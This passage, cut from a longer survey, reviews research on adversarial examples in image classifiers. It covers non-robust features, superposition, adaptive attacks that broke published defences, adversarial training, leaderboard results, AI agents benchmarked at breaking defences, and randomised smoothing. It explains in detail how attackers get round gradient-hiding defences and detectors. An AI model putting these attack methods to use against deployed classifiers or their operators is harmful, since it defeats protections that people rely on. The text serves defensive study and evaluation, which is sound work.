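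1. The output is no further than a from zero.
2. The slope of the output at the input is at least C.
3. The slope changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C.

The slope is therefore at least 2C/3 over that whole distance. An attacker who follows it changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is enough to move the output past zero.

The third step is in effect a claim that the network is nearly linear around the input, so the theorem is partly a rigorous version of the linear explanation. Its main limitation is that it assumes random weights. An untrained network has not learned to recognize a panda, so the perturbation only replaces one arbitrary answer with another. Training could make the network more or less fragile. The proof also requires a fixed number of layers whose width doesn't grow much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function (the nonlinear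 operation between layers). The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU, one of the most common activation functions, although the same method may extend to it.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues argued that a fooled classifier is still doing what it was trained to do. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class but that people can't see. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the class, so it uses these patterns too, and an attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation.

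Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image. For example, a texture could add 0.01 to certain pixels in photographs of cats and subtract 0.01 in photographs of dogs. This feature would be useful because it predicts the class perfectly, but non-robust because an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.02 could turn the cat version into the dog version.

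To show that real photographs contain such features, they trained a classifier on images whose labels look wrong to people:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.
2. For each training image they picked a target class, either at random or by moving one place along the list of classes, so that every dog became a "frog" and every frog a "horse".
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to find a small perturbation that made the classifier give the target answer.
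4. They saved the perturbed image with the target class as its label. To a person, it was a picture of a dog with the label "frog".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone.
6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered test images with the correct labels.

If perturbations were meaningless noise, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful about real photographs. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

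| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The classifier trained on shifted labels got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, while guessing would score 10%. This is lower than the previous result but more impressive, because everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong answer. A classifier that had learned from the visible shapes would label real dogs as frogs, so this one must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

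In a second experiment, the team rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. Changing only the training data raised robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%. Adversarial training on the original images reached 82.5%.

The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will pick up many of the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images. Transferred attacks tended to succeed more often against the designs that learned more from those images.

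But some adversarial examples don't seem to use such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2019, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common these examples are. For each network under attack, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changes the outputs of the other four, it has probably altered a pattern in the data that all five learned. If those outputs hardly change, the perturbation exploits a quirk of one network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

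Each adversarial example's score ranges from 0, if the perturbation had no effect on the other networks, to 1, if it affected them as much as swapping one real image for another of a different class. The table gives the share of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that scored below 0.1.

| Budget | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
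| Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

Most of the successful attacks exploited bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none did at 8/255, a common budget in tests on CIFAR-10. When the team repeated the mislabelled-image experiment, they got accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. With perturbations designed not to affect the other networks, the accuracies were only 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

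Bugs were also easier to disrupt. After a random flip, crop, rotation or change of colour, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label, but 86% of the non-transferring ones went back to the right one. A training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly made bugs rarer but did not increase the perturbation needed to alter shared features. That suggests two separate weaknesses, though Crawford and colleagues think real attacks fall on a spectrum between them. Their measure would wrongly count a real pattern in the data as a bug if only one of the five networks happened to learn it.

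Their results also complicate the experiment with rebuilt images. In their version, the network trained on these images had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network still had 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 altered shared features, so the non-robust features had apparently come back. It may not be possible to remove them from the data permanently, because what counts as a feature depends partly on how a network processes the image.

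### Superposition

In practice, a network layer with room for 500 independent quantities represents many more than 500 features by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. This works because only a few features are present in any one image, so the overlaps rarely cause much interference. An attacker can deliberately cause that interference by perturbing the image.

A simple example is a made-up network with four classes and a layer of only two dimensions. The layer stores the network's evidence as a point on a map. Evidence for "cat" moves the point east, "dog" north, "truck" west and "ship" south. The score for each class is how far the point lies in that class's direction.

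Suppose an image contains 1.0 units of evidence for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and none for the other classes. The point lies 1.0 east and 0.8 north, so the network correctly answers "cat". An attacker then adds 0.3 units of evidence for "truck". This moves the point west, to 0.7 east and 0.8 north, and the network answers "dog", even though the attacker hasn't changed the evidence for "cat" or "dog" and the image still contains more evidence for "cat" than for anything else. With four dimensions, one for each class, the same change would have raised only the score for "truck".

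In general, if aᵢ is the amount of feature i in the image and vᵢ is the direction that represents it (with length 1), the network's reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

The sum is the interference. The product vᵢ · vⱼ is zero if the two directions are at right angles, but a space with n dimensions can hold at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another. A real layer may hold thousands of overlapping features, so an attacker can shift a reading by a large amount while changing each feature only slightly. This is the linear argument applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

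Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes vulnerability, using small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, since networks pack in more features when each one is rare. Attacks did more damage as superposition increased, except for a dip when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. They then tested the reverse by training the networks adversarially, which reduced superposition. The average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

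Gorton and Lewis have weaker evidence from a realistic network. Nobody can count the features in an image classifier directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders described adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, more accurately than the ordinary version, as one would expect if the robust versions contained less superposition. In the ordinary version's last stage, an average of 126 features were active for unaltered images and 351 for images altered by PGD. FGSM, another attack, raised the average only to 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and see whether its robustness changed as a result.

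*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first posted October 2025) made the predictions more exact. The simplest networks in the study took the evidence for several classes as input, compressed it into fewer dimensions and had to output the class with the most evidence. Because the researchers knew the correct answer for any input, they could tell a real adversarial example from a perturbation that had changed the true class. They could also calculate the best perturbation from the directions of the features alone. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and random perturbations score 0.

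When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

Researchers explained why attacks transfer between networks by studying networks that compressed seven classes into two dimensions. When the evidence for each class varied independently, different training runs arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the researchers made neighbouring classes tend to appear together, every run settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

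Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. With two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on uninvolved classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. The two-dimensional classifier, where the mechanism was clearest, was also a poor one, with an accuracy on unperturbed images of 58.7%, against 89.3% with ten dimensions. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers often have hundreds of dimensions before the output, but training may leave most of them almost unused. The team also trained classifiers with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, and varied the strength of weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. Under the weakest penalty, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, and the correlation was 0.14. Under the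 strongest, 6 dimensions did, and the correlation was 0.79. Overlap between classes can therefore shape attacks even in a network with many more dimensions than classes, though it predicted little when the penalty was weak. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account to non-robust features. He used the same kind of reconstruction network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong to represent robust features and 70 weak to represent non-robust ones. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings he tested. With ordinary training, it kept all 100 features at two of those settings. On this view, adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops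 its non-robust features and has fewer left to pack into its dimensions.

The result is clear-cut partly because of how Elimadi set up the experiment. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the network's error grows with the square of the size, so dropping a weak feature added about 1/900 as much error as dropping a strong one. The attacker could also wipe out a weak feature with a small perturbation. In a photograph, however, a faint non-robust feature may still be valuable for telling a cat from a dog, and a classifier would lose accuracy by dropping it. Elimadi also chose the four settings from the range in which adversarial training had already made networks drop more features.

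### How much of image space a class occupies

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the set of images that a network confidently puts in a class. For "cat", this is every possible image that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, including images that look like static to a person. If the set spreads through nearly all of image space, then any photograph of a dog is probably close to some part of it, and a small perturbation will move the photograph into the set.

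To sample the set, the researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels along the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident. They then estimate in how many dimensions the samples vary. One of their two measures, the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. If the samples vary equally in all 3,072 directions available to a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio is 3,072. If they vary in only one, it is 1. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and it gives only a lower limit when the true dimension is high.

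| | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| One class in an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| One class in the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The results for larger images were similar. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a class had a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, had similarly high ratios for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

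The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks had lower dimensions, and the images they confidently put in a class lay further from random noise. The samples looked like a recognisable horse, dog or deer in a few classes of the most robust networks, where the participation ratio was around 80 to 140, but looked like noise in nearly all other cases. Nobody had trained these networks to have low dimensions, so the correlation supports the account.

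The correlation between dimension and robust accuracy doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability. The robust networks are generally robust because of adversarial training, which could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy independently. The sampling method also makes the two quantities hard to separate. It starts from random noise, which has a participation ratio of almost exactly 3,072. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change to the noise makes it classify the result as "cat" with high confidence, the samples will still be nearly pure noise, and their participation ratio will also be close to 3,072. A high ratio may therefore partly measure fragility, which would make its correlation with robust accuracy much less surprising.

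The measured "dimension" describes how evenly the samples spread out. In the strict mathematical sense, the set of all images that a network classifies with more than 90% confidence has the full 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. This is because confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so each of these images is surrounded by a small region, extending in every direction, where the confidence is still above 90%.

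Salvatore and colleagues make a causal argument using an idealised shape. They calculate the distance from a random point to an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) in the space of CIFAR-10 images. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. A perturbation that changes every pixel by 8/255 has a squared L2 length of only about 3. The calculation gets the direction of the effect right, but by itself it still puts even a full-dimensional set much farther away than such a perturbation can move an image.

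### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these accounts explain different things and could all be right. Near-linearity explains how many tiny changes add up to a large one. Non-robust features explain why some of the effective changes mean nothing to people, and superposition explains how a change to one feature can affect another. Gorton and Lewis also use superposition to reinterpret the mislabelled-image experiment. In their account, a perturbation that works through interference still contains traces of real features, so a second network could learn from it.

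The two accounts imply different results for a network with ample room for every feature. After ordinary training, it would still be vulnerable if brittle patterns in the data are enough to cause vulnerability, but largely robust if interference is the main cause. The toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues were robust when they had enough room, but their data contained no brittle patterns, so this result doesn't settle which account is right. A decisive experiment would require removing superposition from a real image classifier, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do.

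The transfer of attacks between networks could in principle also distinguish the two explanations. Ilyas and colleagues predict transfer whenever two networks learn the same patterns, while the superposition account also requires the networks to arrange those patterns in similar ways. With real photographs, the two conditions tend to occur together. Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers from different training runs had very similar overlaps between classes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. Telling the explanations apart would require networks that learn the same patterns but arrange them differently.

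If the argument from concentration of measure is correct, robust accuracy will stop improving at some level whatever anyone does. This is the most pessimistic prediction, and it is difficult to test because a plateau could also mean that researchers have not yet found the right training method.

Researchers could test the dimension account by penalising dimension directly, without using adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this with curvature, and robust accuracy rose from 0.0% to 36.3%. If the penalty reduced dimension but robust accuracy stayed near zero, high dimension would seem to be a symptom of fragility rather than its cause.

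## Experiments with defences on image classifiers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences for image classifiers to be ineffective. Many failed because, like defensive distillation, they made the gradient useless to an attacker without moving the adversarial examples any further from the original images. Adversarial training has held up much better, but its best version still gets about a quarter of the images wrong in the standard test.

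### Hidden gradients

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. Making a pixel of 0.52 slightly brighter has no effect on the output, because the pixel still rounds to 0.5. The slope is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. But raising a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so small perturbations can still change the classification. An attacker can find them by keeping the rounding when running the network but ignoring it when calculating slopes.

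In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three ways a defence can hide its gradient and built an attack for each.

| What the attacker finds | Typical cause | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| No slope, or a wrong one | A step such as rounding, which has no useful derivative | Calculate slopes through a smooth stand-in for that step |
| A different slope on every run | Random resizing of the image, or randomly switching off parts of the network | Average the slope over many random draws |
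| A slope that shrinks to nothing or grows without limit | A long loop of computations that "cleans" the image first | Search only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged |

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, whose developers had claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients. The team broke six of those completely and one partly.

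One of the six defences resized each photograph at random and added a random border. Its developers had considered an attack that averaged over many of these random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The strongest attack they ran left the classifier with an accuracy of 32.8%. When Athalye and colleagues ran the averaging attack, accuracy fell to zero. The randomness had only made the gradient noisy, though it can be useful in other defences, such as randomised smoothing, which relies on it to prove robustness.

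Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to give 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. The new attack reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The defence's developers had trained the network against a weak attack, and the network had learned to resist only that one.

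Their own results had contained a warning. Adversarial examples transferred from another network had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can do anything that an attacker without it can do, so a white-box attack that does worse must be a poor one. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a hidden gradient:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
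- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't help the attacker, or an unlimited one doesn't bring accuracy to zero.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Athalye and colleagues concluded that anyone proposing a defence should test it with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after the defence is complete by someone who knows exactly how it works. Other researchers soon accepted this rule. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defences whose developers tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

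Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. Almost all of the defences had come with adaptive tests, but their developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one.

For example, a defence called k-Winners-Take-All kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss changes in many small jumps. The slope at one point gives no information about the loss beyond the next jump. The defence's developers reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image, which smoothed out the jumps. Following the averaged slope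 for 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

Other developers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples. One detector added random noise to each image and checked whether the class scores shifted by an unusual amount. This caught typical PGD examples, which the network classifies with abnormally high confidence. It also caught typical Carlini-Wagner examples, which lie so close to the boundary that noise pushes them back over it. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues perturbed each image until its scores matched those of a real photograph from another class. The simplest version of the detector caught 17% of these attacks, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

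Tramèr and colleagues think people cannot automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. If so, a robust accuracy figure depends partly on how skilled and determined the tester was.

### Adversarial training

The two defences in the 2018 study that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the network parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

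min over θ of E[ max J(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ],

where E is the average over training images x and their correct classes y. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.1 on a photograph of a cat and a loss of 3.0 on the worst permitted perturbation of it. Ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct, while adversarial training works on the 3.0.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with PGD. Whenever they adjust the network's parameters, the old perturbations become out of date, so they have to run a new attack every time they use an image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that with the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

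### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack made defences easier to compare by running the same attacks on each, with no settings for the tester to choose. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD, a third looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models and got a lower robust accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

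RobustBench is a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by about 3% of its range. The table shows the most robust entry from each year in which the record rose.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
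| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues was still first in April 2026. Bunzel (2026) points out in *VanillaBench* that the most recent model on the leaderboard in July 2026 still dated from 2024. Researchers may have stopped making progress on this test or lost interest in it.

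A fixed set of attacks can also miss weaknesses specific to one defence, so RobustBench lowers a defence's recorded accuracy when somebody finds a better attack. The MeanSparse defence would lead the table with 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, but an attack that replaced one of the defence's steps with a smooth substitute reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. One 2021 entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker added examples transferred from a related network.

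### AI agents as testers

If every defence needs its own attack, an AI agent might be able to design those attacks. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well agents can do this. They filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code, and tried to run each one. Most didn't work after a few hours of effort, typically because the code needed outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a Google teaching course, which have the same kinds of weakness but much cleaner code.

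The agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that perturbed the images within a set limit. The attack succeeded if the defended classifier's accuracy fell below half of its accuracy on unperturbed images. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research defences. The later Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defences.

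Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed before it had to design an attack. It got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a usable form and obtained a gradient for 22 of them. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a multi-step attack on 11. None of the models that Carlini and colleagues tested could break any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also never worked out the correct fix when a defence hid its gradient and the attack stalled.

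These figures describe models from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now, particularly since much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. A perfect score may also be impossible, because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained networks. If a network can keep more than half of its clean accuracy under even the best attack, the agent is still counted as failing. The cost was already low in 2025, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

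### Larger networks and more data

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training would eventually solve the problem if developers used enough data and computation. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on between 5 and 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, so they used image generators to make the rest. They then fitted the results to formulas such as

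L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where L is the loss under attack (combined with the loss on unaltered images), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited amounts of both. In the full version, B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data its developers had used. With the same computation, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the old record. The new record of 73.71% came from a larger run with 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

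The long-term prediction is that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Three ways of fitting the data gave similar results, but all extrapolate from one family of networks to up to a billion times more computation than the team ever used. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, though it seems safe to conclude that scaling up the 2024 methods is not a practical way to reach 90%.

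### Attacked images that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues found a possible cause of the limit near 90%. They looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack, and some of the perturbed images no longer showed what their labels said. A small photograph of a horse, for instance, could end up looking like something else. This would be a simpler explanation for the limit than the argument from concentration of measure, which implies that every classifier must have many inputs near its boundaries.

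Three people and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled all 2,629 perturbed images. The researchers treated an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In the others, the object had become too unclear to recognise.

Assuming people would label the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit for networks. The agreement is suggestive, but the comparison has several weaknesses. All three people belonged to the research team. The network had also misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack, so some of them may have been hard to recognise anyway. The attacker had optimised the perturbations against the network, so 90.46% doesn't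 measure how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool people.

Invalid images explain only a small part of the network's errors. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them from the test, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, so it still misclassified about a fifth of the valid images.

### More data without adversarial training

Many widely used image models have learned from billions of photographs without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether the extra data makes them more robust. They compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested visible changes, such as shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns and artistic renderings of the same object, none of which used the model's gradient.

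Zimmerli and colleagues separated the effect of training data from that of parameter count. They found that ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by only 0.46 percentage points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.5. At 0.46 points per tenfold increase, going from the smallest dataset in the study to the largest would lower the rate by only about 2 points. Before the two effects were separated, models trained on ten times as much data had a rate 3.2 points lower on average, but these models also tended to have more parameters.

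The quality of the training data seemed to matter more than the quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed on 10.3% of the altered images. Models trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well. The study doesn't show how any of these models would cope with small, optimised perturbations, which reduce the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to zero.

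### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Researchers usually report a robust network's clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's for comparison, so the loss is easy to miss. Bunzel calculated it for all 186 robust models in four of the leaderboard's tests. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, first against the best ordinary model for the same images and then against an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

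| Test | Models | Loss against best ordinary model | Loss against similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model exaggerates the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, because that model often has a better design too. The comparison with an ordinary model of the same design is fairer, but Bunzel could not find published figures for the exact design in about half the cases and had to use a related one. This comparison may also understate the loss for the strongest CIFAR-10 networks, because their developers trained them on millions of generated images that were not used to train the ordinary networks.

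The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk over time. The current CIFAR-10 record holder is 5.8 points behind the best ordinary model, but it still misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images instead of 0.5%, more than twelve times as many. An operator who adopted it would face this higher error rate even when nobody was attacking. Some developers reduce the loss by combining an ordinary network with a robust one. Two such combinations on the leaderboard have clean accuracy above 95% and robust accuracies of 68.06% and 69.71%.

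If Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, we would expect a robust network to lose some accuracy, because it has to do without those features.

### More computation for each answer

Instead of putting more resources into training, developers can let a model reason for longer before it answers. Earlier work found that longer reasoning made language models more resistant to many text attacks but helped much less against perturbed images, where the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suspected that reasoning can help only if the model still perceives the attacked image reasonably well.

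They tested three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, with different amounts of adversarial training. The test used 200 photographs that other researchers had perturbed with a budget of 16/255. The perturbations targeted other models, so they worked on LLaVA only by transfer. The model had to pick the right label out of 30, either immediately or after reasoning in writing.

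| Adversarial training | Unaltered, immediate | Unaltered, with reasoning | Perturbed, immediate | Perturbed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning helped the adversarially trained versions more on perturbed images, as the team had predicted, but it helped them by almost the same amount on unaltered images. Reasoning seems to have made them better at identifying objects in general, while adversarial training made them resistant to the attack. The heavily trained version was no less accurate on perturbed images than on unaltered ones, even when it answered immediately.

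McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box attacks with a much larger budget of 64/255. They told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture, then repeated a correct description of the object in the prompt to use more computation. With five repetitions, the attacker needed an average of 63 PGD steps against the heavily trained version, up from 25 without the instruction. For the version with no adversarial training, the average rose only from 6.2 to 7.4.

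A model that takes more steps to attack is not necessarily safer. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that a defence gains nothing if it only slows the attack. In one example, though, the attacker could make the robust model call a football a cube only by making the ball look like a cube, and the resemblance was stronger when the prompt contained the instruction. This is a better sign than the step count, because a person might notice such a change. The experiments used models that answer questions about images, so their results are not comparable with the 73.71% on CIFAR-10.

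### Other kinds of change and other inputs

A robust accuracy of 73.71% applies only to CIFAR-10 and to an L∞ budget of 8/255. A network with this score may be much weaker against an attacker with different limits. Athalye and colleagues note that training on L∞ perturbations gives only limited protection against perturbations bounded by another distance.

Zimmerli and colleagues saw something similar with visible changes. They trained a network on photographs overlaid with geometric patterns, and it then coped with patterns of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours. Talluri describes a larger comparison by Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy was below chance.

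Adversarial training is harder to apply to malware than to images because it requires a set of permitted changes that the developer can search thousands of times during training. For images, the set is simple because each pixel may change by at most ε. For malware, the set contains every change that leaves the program working, and nobody can list all of these changes or search them by following a gradient. Developers who harden malware detectors this way therefore have to choose some kinds of change to train on, and an attacker can use others.

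## Proofs that no small perturbation will work

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a given input within a stated distance changes the classifier's answer, so a better attack cannot invalidate the proof later. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate.

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which can be very far apart. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. A verification program then spent up to ten minutes on each of the first 500 test images and certified none. This result doesn't show that all 500 have adversarial examples, because practical programs often stop without an answer or rely on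 rough estimates. In the worst case, the time needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. It turns any base classifier into a "smoothed" one, whose answer is the class that the base classifier gives most often when random noise covers the image. Other researchers had already proposed the method with weaker guarantees when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the best possible one. Their procedure has four steps:

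1. Make 100 copies of the image, adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and note the base classifier's most common answer.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that answer.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of that answer, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer within an L2 distance of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

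Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. If σ = 0.5 and roughly 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same answer, then p = 0.99 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof works because a perturbation much smaller than the noise hardly changes the collection of noisy copies. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of copies by δ, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The worst base classifier for the defender has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all its wrong answers on the side the attacker is moving towards. Even then, the probability of the original answer is still

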